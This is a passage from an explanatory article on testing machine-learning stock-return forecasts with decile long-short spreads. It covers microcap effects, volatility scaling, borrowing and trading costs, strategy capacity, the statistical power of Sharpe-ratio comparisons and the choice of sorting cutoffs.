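For the last row, Avramov and colleagues dropped every month from a year before a company's credit rating was downgraded to a year after. Rating agencies downgrade a company when it becomes less likely to repay its debts. The exclusion raised the bottom decile's average return from 0.06% to 1.10%, so much of the profit from short selling came from companies in or near financial trouble. But a cautious investor would not have earned the resulting spread of 0.67%, because the exclusion relies on hindsight. Nobody knows a year ahead which companies an agency will downgrade.

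Part of the loss comes from training the network on all stocks with equal weight, which lets microcaps heavily influence what it learns. When Avramov and colleagues trained it only on larger companies, the spread among those companies rose from 1.24% to 1.51%, and the alpha from 0.35% to 0.66%.

Simpler methods than neural networks also depend on microcaps. Excluding these stocks cut the spread for an ordinary regression's forecasts from 1.22% to 0.47%, and the average spread across 94 sorts, each on one company characteristic, from 0.37% to 0.23%.

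*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* concludes that the profits from machine-learning signals come mainly from stocks that are hard to arbitrage, meaning that professional investors cannot easily correct a wrong price by trading. It also finds that the signals remain profitable in long positions and in recent years.

The influence of small stocks differs between countries. Baruník and colleagues sorted stocks by their network's forecasts of average return. In the United States, the bottom decile returned −2.37% a month among all stocks and −0.48% in a sample of liquid ones. In Japan, the figures were −1.24% and −1.13%, so the low returns there did not depend on illiquid stocks.

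Forecast horizon matters too. Cakici, Fieberg, Metko and Zaremba trained several machine-learning models on 153 characteristics of US stocks from 1972 to 2020, and Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies* summarizes their results. The models worked best for monthly forecasts, small companies and early data, and alphas from monthly forecasts were about twice as high as those from yearly ones. The least favourable conditions were yearly forecasts over the last two decades for big companies, which make up 90% of the market's value. Alphas in that case ranged from −3.66% to −0.36% a year. Average returns often stayed positive, but an investor could have earned as much from well-known factor strategies.

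### The case for NYSE breakpoints and value weights

*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017) argues that researchers should design their sorts to limit the influence of microcaps. Microcaps account for about 3% of the market's value but 60% of its stocks. They have the highest equal-weighted returns, and their returns and characteristics vary the most. They are also expensive to trade, so Hou and colleagues regard many of the profits that tests find in microcaps as more apparent than real.

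Their remedy combines NYSE breakpoints with value weights, because neither is enough alone. If a researcher takes breakpoints from all stocks, microcaps can fill most of an extreme decile, and value weighting then mostly shifts weight from one tiny company to another. Breakpoints from NYSE stocks put a tenth of that exchange's companies in every decile, so each extreme decile contains some larger firms. Value weights then give those firms more influence on the decile's return than the microcaps. Value weights also better reflect the gains and losses of investors as a whole, who have most of their money in large companies.

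Hou and colleagues applied this design to 447 published anomalies, characteristics that earlier studies had linked to higher or lower returns, using data from 1967 to 2014. The decile spread was not statistically significant at the 5% level for 286 of them (64%), including 95 of the 102 that measure trading frictions such as low liquidity.

They read this as evidence of widespread p-hacking, the practice of trying different methods until a result looks significant. But their test cannot fully separate anomalies that fail because they were flukes from those that are real but exist mainly among small stocks, whose influence the test is designed to limit.

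### The case for keeping small stocks

Small companies' stocks are probably mispriced more often, because few analysts follow them and large funds cannot buy enough of their shares to make research worthwhile. If mispricing is largest among these stocks, a good model should give them the most extreme forecasts, and excluding them from the test would understate the model's forecasting ability.

Value weights can also distort results, because a few giant companies can dominate a decile's return. Peng and Wang therefore repeated their value-weighted test twice, once without the smallest 20% of stocks and once without the largest 20%. Their deep networks with shortcuts had a Sharpe ratio of 2.07 with all stocks, 1.87 without the smallest and 2.78 without the largest. Small stocks matter even with value weights, but the portfolio still did well without the smallest fifth.

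Extreme deciles are not always made up of tiny companies. In Han's strategy, the average company in the long leg was larger than the market average, and the average company in the short leg was only moderately smaller. The strategy still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 without microcaps.

A more serious worry is that some of the apparent mispricing in small stocks is an artifact of the price data. Dealers buy a share for slightly less than they sell it for, and the last trade of the month can happen at either price. Suppose a share is worth a steady $2.00, and dealers buy at $1.98 and sell at $2.02. If this month's last trade is at $1.98, the share seems to have fallen, and next month's closing price will average $2.00, a gain of about 1%. If the last trade is at $2.02, the average result is a loss of about 1%.

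A model that learns to buy last month's losers and sell last month's winners can show a spread of about 2% a month from bid-ask bounce alone, with no change in the stocks' value. The gap between bid and ask prices is widest for small, illiquid stocks, and last month's return is the strongest input in these models. An equal-weighted spread among microcaps may therefore reflect both real mispricing and bid-ask bounce.

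Testing on all stocks helps show whether a model has learned anything, and much of the evidence comes from small stocks. Results that exclude microcaps are more relevant to large investors.

### Comparing deciles at the same volatility

Volatility, unlike company size, is easy to adjust for. An investor can put part of the money into a volatile decile and the rest into government bills, which reduces the excess return and the volatility in the same proportion. The table shows the deciles from the four-layer network of Gu and colleagues, each scaled to the 4.26% volatility of decile 5.

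| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (%) | −0.52 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Return at equal volatility (%) | −0.29 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The top decile beats the ninth by 0.49 points before the adjustment and by 0.09 points after it, so most of its lead is extra return for extra volatility. The bottom decile is still 0.52 points below the second after the adjustment. The adjustment therefore weakens the network's ability to pick the very best stocks more than its ability to find bad ones.

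He, Lv and Zhou (2025), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, build a similar adjustment into their test. Their models forecast the probability that a stock will beat the market. They multiply each decile's return by the ratio of the bottom decile's volatility to its own,

$$r^{\text{adj}}_{j,t}=r_{j,t}\,\frac{\sigma_{1,t}}{\sigma_{j,t}},$$

and estimate both volatilities from the previous 36 months, so the adjustment uses only information that an investor would have had.

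When stocks are sorted by a logistic regression's forecasts, the bottom decile has a volatility of 7.77% a month and the top decile 4.65%. An investor who buys a dollar of the top decile and shorts a dollar of the bottom is long calm stocks and short volatile ones, which amounts to a bet against the market. Enlarging the long leg to about $1.67 for each dollar sold short gives the two legs equal volatility. This raises the spread from 1.75% to 2.61% a month and its Sharpe ratio from 1.06 to 1.46. Much of the higher return comes from the added borrowing, so the Sharpe ratio is the fairer comparison.

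The same adjustment would change the decile spread's Sharpe ratio much less for return forecasts like those of the four-layer network, because the spread's long and short legs are almost equally volatile.

*Building Cross-Sectional Systematic Strategies By Learning to Rank* (2020) scales every decile to an annual volatility of about 16%. Returns still generally rose from the bottom decile to the top for every strategy except random selection, and they rose most steeply for models trained directly to rank stocks.

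Another approach is to control for volatility before forming the portfolio. Wu, Yan and Ma (2025) trained networks to forecast each stock's return and volatility. They sorted stocks first by predicted volatility and then by predicted return, so that the return ranking compares stocks of similar risk. LeCompte reports in *Machine Learning Predictions of Stock Returns and Volatilities* that these long-short portfolios had Sharpe ratios of about 3.0 with equal weights and 1.5 with value weights, before trading costs. Sorting on predicted return alone gave ratios that were lower by 1.0 and 0.4, respectively.

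Neither method makes the stocks larger or easier to trade. Wu, Yan and Ma excluded only shares priced below $1 and companies worth less than $5 million, so many microcaps remained in their sample. The gain was smaller with value weights, which suggests that part of it came from these microcaps.

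## How much of the spread could an investor earn?

The decile spread is the return on a portfolio that trades for free, borrows shares for free and never moves a price. An investor with one dollar in each leg would earn something closer to

$$S_{\text{net}}=\bar S-c\,(v_L+v_S)-\frac{f}{12},$$

where $c$ is the cost of trading one dollar of stock, $v_L$ and $v_S$ are the dollars traded each month per dollar in the long and short legs, and $f$ is the yearly fee for borrowing the shares sold short. A fund that cannot sell short gets only the long leg.

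### What each leg contributes

Let $R_b$ be the return on a benchmark, such as an index of all the stocks in the test. The spread then splits into two parts:

$$R_{10}-R_1=(R_{10}-R_b)+(R_b-R_1).$$

A long-only fund that buys the top decile earns the benchmark return plus the part of the spread that comes from the top decile beating the benchmark. The benchmark return is not a reward for forecasting, because the fund could have earned it cheaply by buying an index.

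The table splits two of the equal-weighted spreads that Gu and colleagues published. The benchmark is the average of all ten deciles, and the figures are in percent a month.

| Model | Spread | Top decile above average | Bottom decile below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 1.34 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Network, 3 layers | 3.27 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

A fund that only buys stocks therefore misses half of the network's spread. The share it misses is probably higher among larger companies, because the network's top decile depends on microcaps far more than its bottom decile does. Without microcaps, the short leg would supply 70% of the spread if the average stock still earned about 0.72%.

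A long-only fund can still use the bottom of the ranking by not owning those stocks, but it gains much less than a short seller. If it leaves out the bottom decile and spreads the money over the other nine, its return rises by a ninth of the gap, or 0.18% a month for the network.

### A larger spread with a worse long leg

One model can beat another on the long-short spread but do worse for a long-only fund. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports such a case. Its system, Agora, uses language-model agents to invent trading signals for Chinese stocks. Some propose formulas based on prices and trading volume, some propose ways of scoring the formulas, and others review the results.

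After 100 rounds, the researchers combined the 30 signals with the highest IC in the training years. They tested the combination on stocks in the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, over 91 trading days from January to May 2026, sorting the stocks into deciles every five days. The closest competing method was AlphaGen, which searches for formulas using reinforcement learning.

| Return (% a year) | Agora | AlphaGen |
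|---|---|---|
| Long-short portfolio | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Top decile | 6.46 | 12.3 |
| Equal-weighted index | 9.75 | 9.75 |

Agora had the larger long-short return, but its top decile did worse than the index, while AlphaGen's did better. Agora's advantage came from its bottom decile, which lost 27.4%. A long-only fund choosing between the two top deciles would have earned more from AlphaGen's. If the fund used Agora's signals, it would have done better to hold everything except the bottom decile than to hold only the top decile. The portfolio without the bottom decile would have returned roughly 14%.

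The returns on the two legs of Agora's portfolio differ by only 33.9 percentage points. The 48.4% figure is higher because it compounds the daily difference between them over a year.

These results don't show which system is better. The difference between the two portfolios' daily returns has a t-statistic of only 0.19. The researchers ran Agora once and AlphaGen three times with different random starts, and the table shows the best AlphaGen run. That run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.334, while the average of the three was −0.755.

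The long-short returns also leave out most of the cost of trading. The test charges 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per dollar traded, for commission and tax. When Li, Liu and Liu raised the charge to 45 basis points, Agora's long-short return rose from 48.4% to 49.8%. Higher costs cannot raise a real investor's return. The test probably subtracts costs from both deciles' returns before taking the difference, which makes shorting the bottom decile look more profitable. Charging costs against both the long and short positions would give a return of about 42% at the lower cost and 21% at the higher one. The study's chart of the portfolio's value shows a gain of 10.5% over the 91 days, or about 32% a year, which is also below the reported 48.4%. None of these figures includes a fee for borrowing shares.

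### What it costs to borrow the short leg

Short sellers usually borrow through a broker, which borrows from owners such as mutual funds and pension funds. Most loans last one night, so the borrowing fee can change every day, but a stock that is expensive to borrow this month is usually expensive next month too. The owner receives part of the fee and the broker keeps the rest. Standard databases of stock returns leave the fee out, so most published decile spreads do too.

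Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2023), in *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, added it back. They sorted US stocks into equal-weighted deciles on each of 162 characteristics that earlier research had linked to returns, and measured returns from July 2006 to December 2020. They excluded shares priced below $1 and companies worth less than $50 million. The table shows the average results across all 162 sorts, in percent a month.

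| Version | Bottom decile | Top decile | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fees | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Without stocks that cost over 1% a year to borrow | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| After fees | 1.03 | 1.02 | −0.01 |

Before fees, deciles 3 to 10 all earned between 0.95% and 1.00%, so nearly all the spread came from the short leg. The expensive stocks made up 12% of all observations but 22% of the bottom decile, and without them the spread was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With each stock compared to similar companies, the spread fell from 0.15% before fees to −0.02% after them. In a later version of the paper, the figures are 0.14% and −0.01%.

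Earlier work on eight such portfolios found that they still made money after stock-lending fees. Muravyev and colleagues point out that this work used the fees share owners receive, which are lower than the fees short sellers pay.

A machine-learning spread is many times larger than 0.16% a month, so an average fee would not erase it. The table implies that the bottom decile cost about 0.23% a month to borrow, a tenth of the four-layer network's 2.26% spread. But fees vary widely, with a median of 0.38% a year and a mean of 1.67%. The most expensive 1% of observations cost at least 30% a year, or 2.5% a month, which is more than the network's whole spread.

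A model that is good at finding losers will probably pick many stocks that are expensive to borrow, and be least useful among stocks with the lowest fees, because short sellers pay high fees only for shares they strongly expect to fall. *The Loan Fee Anomaly* (2021) compared the borrowing fee with 102 published characteristics as a predictor of US stock returns from 2006 to 2019. Sorting on the fee gave the highest average long-short return and made money in the largest share of months, 68%.

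### What it costs to trade every month

Gu and colleagues report that their networks' portfolios turn over 110% to 130% a month. This figure must describe each leg separately, because their formula divides by the value of the holdings, which would be about zero for the long and short positions combined. Replacing a whole leg counts as 200%, because the investor sells and buys its full value. That scale fits the 172.6% they report for a sort on last month's return, which replaces most of its stocks every month.

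At 120% turnover, an investor with a dollar in each leg trades $2.40 a month. The table shows how much the cost of this trading reduces the four-layer network's spread.

| Cost per dollar traded (basis points) | Monthly cost (%) | Spread left (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.63 |

A cost of 94 basis points would eliminate the spread. If the 120% covered both legs together, monthly costs would be half as large.

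Which row applies depends on the stocks and on who is trading. Paying 25 basis points to trade a large company's shares would be a poor result for a professional, but the top and bottom deciles hold many small, thinly traded stocks. Muravyev and colleagues cite estimates by Novy-Marx and Velikov that strategies with moderate turnover lose 20 to 57 basis points a month to trading costs. They also cite a competing argument that institutions pay much less than market-wide price data suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, concludes that the evidence is conditional, since heavy trading can destroy a strategy's profits while some slower strategies work at large scale.

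An investor could earn little of the spread from sorts on a single characteristic. Based on the years since 2005, Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimate that an investor should expect 4 basis points a month after trading costs. That estimate does not deduct the cost of short selling, which averages 10 to 20 basis points a month.

Daily trading leaves even less room for trading costs. In *Foreign Signal Radar*, Jiao (2025) forecast the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2012 to early 2022 using past returns in 47 foreign markets. Each day, the portfolio bought the 5% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 5% with the lowest. Its return, adjusted for common risk factors, was 3.80 to 5.77 basis points a day, depending on the model. Replacing both legs every day means trading four dollars for each dollar in a leg, so at 1.5 basis points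 per dollar traded, the trades would cost more than even the highest of these returns. If only a quarter of each leg changed each day, the break-even cost for that return would be about 6 basis points per dollar traded.

### Why narrow groups trade more

A stock that falls from the 95th to the 85th percentile of the ranking leaves the top decile but stays in the top fifth. A larger share of a narrow group's stocks are close to the breakpoint, so a larger share cross it each month.

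The size of the effect depends on how stable the forecasts are. Suppose they follow a bell curve and the correlation between a stock's forecasts in successive months is 0.6, which gives a decile portfolio about the turnover that Gu and colleagues report. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier example of a model with an IC of 0.04 and assumes a cost of 25 basis points per dollar traded.

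| Cutoff | Stocks leaving each group in a month | Spread before costs (%) | Trading cost, both legs (%) | Spread left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 2.11 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| 33% | 40% | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Wider groups trade less but also earn less, and trading costs take about 30% of the spread at every cutoff. If all stocks cost the same to trade, widening the groups does not increase the share of the spread an investor keeps.

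Using quintiles instead of deciles can reduce the return earned per dollar traded. The three-layer network's quintile spread is 34% smaller than its decile spread, while its trading would fall by only about 17%. Any advantage of wider groups therefore has to come from including stocks that cost less to trade. If trading in deciles 9 and 2 costs half as much as in deciles 10 and 1, the network's quintile portfolio would match its decile portfolio after costs only when the extreme stocks cost about 1.2% per dollar traded. At that cost, both would earn only 0.3% a month.

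Investors can also trade less without changing the cutoff. One method, which Novy-Marx and Velikov studied, is to set a stricter rule for entering a group than for staying in it. For example, an investor might buy a stock only when it reaches the top 10% and sell it only when it drops out of the top 20%.

### How much money the strategy can take

The cost per dollar traded is not fixed, because a large order pushes the price up while the investor is buying and down while the investor is selling. If this price impact grows in proportion to the order, an investor with capital $q$ who trades $v$ dollars a month per dollar of capital pays $k\,v\,q$ per dollar traded, where $k$ measures how illiquid the stocks are. The monthly cost per dollar of capital is then $k\,v^2 q$. A strategy that earns $\alpha$ before these costs breaks even at

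$$q^*=\frac{\alpha}{k\,v^2}.$$

Halving a strategy's trading quadruples the amount that can be invested in it. A high return per dollar doesn't help much if the strategy trades often or holds illiquid stocks.

In *The Capacity of Equity Anomalies*, Avramov, Bongaerts and colleagues (2026) measured the capacity of 35 strategies using detailed US trading data from 2010 to 2023. They define capacity as the largest starting investment that would still grow at least as fast as cash after trading costs and a hedge against market movements. The two long legs with the highest returns before costs each had a capacity of less than $2 billion, while profitability and cash-flow strategies with much lower returns had capacities of $20 billion to $33 billion.

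Heavy trading and illiquid stocks can each make price impact expensive. A strategy that bets on last month's price moves reversing trades 1.8 times its portfolio's value each month, and with a $10 billion portfolio, price impact costs 1.6% a month. A strategy that sorts stocks by illiquidity trades only 0.12 times its value each month, but its stocks are so hard to trade that price impact still costs 1.2%.

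They also tested a composite based on machine-learning forecasts. With value weights its capacity was $177 million, and with equal weights only $13 million. For comparison, the median hedge fund has about $1.1 billion. The composite's capacity rose steeply when the investor moved only part of the way to the new portfolio each month:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+a\,(w^*_{t+1}-w_t),\qquad 0<a<1.$$

Here $w_t$ is a stock's current weight, $w^*_{t+1}$ is its target weight from the latest sort, and $a$ is the speed of adjustment. If $a$ is 0.2 and a stock drops out of the group, the investor sells a fifth of the position in the first month and still holds about half of it after three months. Partial adjustment brought the capacity of the value-weighted composite to $19 billion, about a hundred times larger than before, and that of the equal-weighted composite to $1.3 billion.

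A strategy at full capacity earns no more than cash, so a sensible investor would stay well below capacity. In the simple formula above, total dollar profit is largest at half the break-even amount.

### Does a test of forecasts need to be a trading plan?

Researchers who report spreads before costs can reply that they are testing whether a model predicts returns. Costs depend on the investor's size, brokers and patience, and they change over time, whereas the return before costs is the same for everyone. The $177 million and the $19 billion come from the same forecasts, so the lower figure reflects how the investor trades more than it reflects the model. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues formally that a forecast can be right and profitable for a small investment, even though trading costs absorb the gain once the investment passes a certain size.

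Adjusting the test for costs can also make its results harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* points out that value weights change what the test measures, because they can hide whether a model can forecast returns for companies other than the largest.

A comparison of spreads before costs is most reliable when the models trade about equally often and depend equally on short selling, since costs then lower all their spreads by similar amounts. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports that its ranking of strategies stayed the same at costs from zero to 50 basis points, and at decile, quintile and tertile cutoffs, but gives no figures for these checks. Agora and AlphaGen don't meet the short-selling condition, since most of Agora's advantage was in stocks that an investor would have had to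 borrow.

Shorting costs can also explain why a forecast works. If a stock is overpriced and cheap to borrow, short sellers will push its price down until shorting it is no longer profitable. The stocks that remain overpriced are disproportionately those that are expensive to short. A model that learns to recognize these stocks will correctly forecast low returns, and its bottom decile will keep earning them for as long as the fees stop short sellers from profiting.

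## How reliable is the spread, and which cutoff measures skill best?

Even before costs, a decile spread is an estimate from one historical period, and it would have been different over another thirty years. Its standard error, $\sigma_S/\sqrt T$ for a monthly spread with volatility $\sigma_S$ over $T$ months, indicates how far off the estimate could be.

The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues had an average value-weighted spread of 2.26% a month over 360 months, with a monthly volatility of 5.80%. The standard error of that average is 0.31 percentage points, so the true average is probably between about 1.7% and 2.9%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many months.

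The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. For the network this is 1.35 × √30, or 7.4, so luck is very unlikely to explain the whole spread. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, the usual threshold.

The formula treats each month's return as independent of the others. If good months tend to follow good months, the data contain less information than the same number of independent months would. Many researchers therefore use the Newey-West method, which adjusts the standard error for such patterns.

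### Telling two Sharpe ratios apart

Comparing two models takes far more data than showing that one works. Suppose two portfolios are scaled so that both have a volatility of 1% a month. Each portfolio's average monthly return, in percent, is then its monthly Sharpe ratio. The gap between the two Sharpe ratios is the average monthly difference in their returns, and a test can check whether that average is too far from zero to be luck.

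The monthly differences have a variance of $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the portfolios. If the portfolios rise and fall together, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels. A further term is necessary because the volatilities are also estimates. Jobson and Korkie published the full formula in 1981, and Memmel corrected it in 2003. For annual Sharpe ratios and $Y$ years of monthly data, it is

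$$\text{Var}(\widehat{SR}_1-\widehat{SR}_2)\approx\frac1Y\left[2-2\rho+\frac{SR_1^2+SR_2^2-2\rho^2SR_1SR_2}{24}\right].$$

The table shows how many years the gap takes to reach 1.96 standard errors under this formula. The calculation assumes that the Sharpe ratios from the test by Gu and colleagues are the true values.

| Four-layer network (1.35) compared with | Sharpe ratio | Years if $\rho$ = 0.5 | Years if $\rho$ = 0.9 |
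|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.61 | 8 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 31 | 6 |
| Three-layer network | 1.20 | 188 | 39 |

With that much data, a test would still miss the gap half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many years of data.

Thirty years of data are therefore enough to distinguish the network from the simple regression, but not to distinguish the five networks from each other. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.15 to 1.35, a gap of 0.20. If the networks were all equally good and their portfolios had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, luck alone would produce a gap of about that size between the best and the worst. The Sharpe ratios are not evidence that four layers are better than one.

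The formula also assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that months are independent. Real portfolios have occasional crashes, and volatile months come in clusters. *Robust Performance Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) proposes a test that works without these assumptions. It draws random blocks of consecutive months from the actual history, joins them into an artificial history, and calculates both Sharpe ratios from it. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the gap between the two ratios varies by chance. The blocks keep volatile months together, and using the same months for both portfolios preserves their correlation.

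### Signal against noise at each cutoff

A wider cutoff lowers the expected spread but averages out more noise. Under the normal benchmark, which assumes returns rise linearly with the forecast, the expected spread at cutoff $p$ is $2\times IC\times\sigma\times\varphi(z)/p$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the breakpoint $z$.

For the noise, suppose each stock's return has a stock-specific volatility of $\sigma_\varepsilon$, and there are $N$ stocks in total. Each leg holds $pN$ of them, so the variance of its average return is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(pN)$. The two legs together have twice that variance. Dividing the expected spread by the noise gives

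$$\frac{2\,IC\,\sigma\,\varphi(z)/p}{\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{2/(pN)}}=\sqrt{2N}\;IC\;\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\times\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt p}.$$

Only the last factor depends on the cutoff. The table shows its value and how many months of data each cutoff needs to match the best cutoff's t-statistic.

| Cutoff | $\varphi(z)/\sqrt p$ | Months needed, relative to the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
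| 1% | 0.267 | 5.70 |
| 5% | 0.461 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 0.555 | 1.31 |
| 20% | 0.626 | 1.03 |
| 27% | 0.636 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.630 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.564 | 1.27 |

To find the maximum, set the derivative of $\varphi(z)/\sqrt p$ to zero. Raising $p$ slightly changes $\varphi(z)$ at the rate $z$, so the condition is

$$2\,p\,z=\varphi(z),$$

which holds at $z=0.612$ and $p=27\%$. By this measure, quintiles and tertiles are almost as good as the best cutoff, while a decile test needs 31% more data.

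The psychologist Truman Kelley derived the 27% figure in 1939, in *The Selection of Upper and Lower Groups for the Validation of Test Items*. To test whether an exam question separates strong students from weak ones, a teacher can compare how often the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring students answer it correctly. Kelley calculated how large those two groups should be. Smaller groups differ more in ability, but a few lucky guesses can distort the comparison. Comparing the returns of the stocks with the highest and lowest forecasts is the same statistical problem.

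Fama and French came close to Kelley's answer by accident when they used the top and bottom 30% of stocks for their 1993 value factor, which gives 0.635 on the scale above. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and Voigts, in *How Robust are Empirical Factor Models to the Choice of Breakpoints?*, quote their explanation: "The splits are arbitrary, however, and we have not searched over alternatives."

### Why the choice matters less in large samples

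The 27% result reflects only stock-specific noise. Stocks also move together, and adding more stocks of the same kind does not remove that shared risk.

In Gu and colleagues' data, each decile holds about 620 stocks. If stock-specific volatility is 15% a month, the noise it leaves in an equal-weighted decile spread is about 0.85 percentage points a month. The four-layer network's equal-weighted spread had a monthly volatility of about 4.7%. Stock-specific noise accounts for only about 3% of the spread's variance, or perhaps 9% if the stocks in the extreme deciles have a volatility of 25%, and nearly all the rest is shared risk.

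Shared risk can be added to the formula. Suppose that it grows in proportion to the gap between the two legs' average scores, with a volatility of $\gamma$ for each unit of score. Writing $g$ for $\varphi(z)/\sqrt p$, the monthly Sharpe ratio of the spread is

$$\frac{IC\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(2Ng^2)}}.$$

The best cutoff is still 27%, because the cutoff affects only $g$. But as the number of stocks grows, the term containing $g$ shrinks towards zero, so the cutoff matters less. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for a model with an IC of 0.04, assuming both volatilities are 15% a month and $\gamma$ is 1.4%.

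| Number of stocks | Decile spread | Quintile spread | Tertile spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 6,200 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Deciles are a poor choice for testing a model on 100 large companies because each leg would hold only ten stocks. With thousands of stocks, the three cutoffs are about equally reliable under these assumptions.

The best cutoff also depends on the straight-line assumption. A quintile portfolio holds twice as many stocks as a decile portfolio, which divides the stock-specific noise by √2. Quintiles are therefore the more sensitive test only if their spread is more than 0.71 times the decile spread. That ratio is 0.80 under the normal benchmark and 0.79 for the three-variable regression of Gu and colleagues. It is only 0.66 for their three-layer network, so deciles detect its skill slightly better.

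That threshold applies when stocks in every decile are equally volatile, but those in the extreme deciles are usually more volatile. If their stock-specific volatility is 22% a month, compared with 15% in the neighbouring deciles, the threshold falls to about 0.61, and the quintile spread is the better test even for the network.

### What happens in real data

The calculations predict that wider cutoffs lower both returns and risk, and that these two effects roughly offset each other in large samples. Studies that vary the cutoff on real stocks mostly agree.

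Walter, Weber and Weiss (2022), in *Non-Standard Errors in Portfolio Sorts*, sorted US stocks from 1968 to 2021 on 40 characteristics that earlier studies had linked to returns, such as momentum and company size. They calculated the spread for each characteristic in thousands of ways, half with quintiles and half with deciles. The table shows average results for seven families of characteristics. The last two columns show the average spread divided by the average standard error, calculated from the published rounded figures.

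| Family | Quintile spread (% a month) | Decile spread (% a month) | Quintile spread / standard error | Decile spread / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.48 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Investment and financing | 0.36 | 0.48 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Intangibles | 0.32 | 0.43 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Valuation | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Size | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Trading frictions | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
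| Profitability | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Decile spreads are about a fifth to a half larger than quintile spreads, but their standard errors are larger by nearly the same proportion. Quintiles have no advantage in any family, and deciles do somewhat better for momentum. After an adjustment for market risk, 73% of the quintile results and 72% of the decile results had t-statistics above 1.96. Using ten groups instead of five therefore changed the size of the average spread much more than the evidence that it existed.

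*Non-standard errors in asset pricing* (Soebhag, Van Vliet and Verwijmeren, 2024) studied cutoffs of 20% and 30% for factor portfolios. *How you sort matters in sorting factor portfolios* (Swedroe, 2022) summarizes an earlier version, which used US data from 1972 to 2021. Moving from 20% to 30% made the portfolios more diversified and easier to trade, but weakened their exposure to the characteristic they were meant to capture. According to Quantpedia's *The Importance of Factor Construction Choices*, the value factor tended to have a higher Sharpe ratio before costs with the 20% cutoff, because the extra return outweighed the extra stock-specific risk.

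Hollstein, Prokopczuk and Voigts instead judged cutoffs by how well the resulting factors explained the returns of other strategies, with less alpha left over being better. They rebuilt the factors in seven well-known models with cutoffs from 10% to 50%, and tested them on 185 long-short portfolios from 1973 to 2018. The models that explained returns best performed best with cutoffs near 30% and worst with 10%. Two older models that include momentum performed best at 10%.

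Hollstein and colleagues generally recommend cutoffs of 20% or 30%. They favour wide groups most strongly when there are few stocks or when sorting on several characteristics at once. Of the models they tested, the one most sensitive to the cutoff divides the market into 18 portfolios, so narrow cutoffs leave some of them with very few stocks. These results concern how best to build factors, and the same cutoffs need not be best for testing a forecast.

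### Testing whether returns rise at every step

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in Asset Returns*, developed a test that uses all the groups. With ten deciles there are nine steps from one group to the next, $\hat\Delta_k=\bar R_k-\bar R_{k-1}$. The test statistic is the smallest of them:

$$J=\min_{k=2,\dots,10}\hat\Delta_k.$$

If the smallest step is clearly above zero, all nine are. To find out how large $J$ could be by luck, the test creates artificial histories:

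1. Draw random blocks of months from the data, keeping the returns of all ten deciles together.
2. Calculate the nine steps in the artificial history and subtract the actual steps. This simulates a world in which all deciles have the same expected return.
3. Record the smallest step, and repeat thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the smallest step is larger than $J$. A low p-value means that such orderly returns would be rare if the true pattern were flat.

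For the value-weighted portfolios of Gu and colleagues, the smallest step in return from one decile to the next is 0.09 points for the four-layer network and −0.25 points for boosted trees, whose seventh decile earned less than the sixth. Although the network's smallest step is small, its returns rose with every decile. If all ten deciles had the same expected return and were equally noisy and equally correlated, the chance of this order would be one in 3.6 million.

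Patton and Timmermann also add up the rises and the falls separately, which is less strict than requiring every step to be positive. For boosted trees, the rises total 1.30 points and the falls 0.31 points, and the difference is the decile spread of 0.99%.

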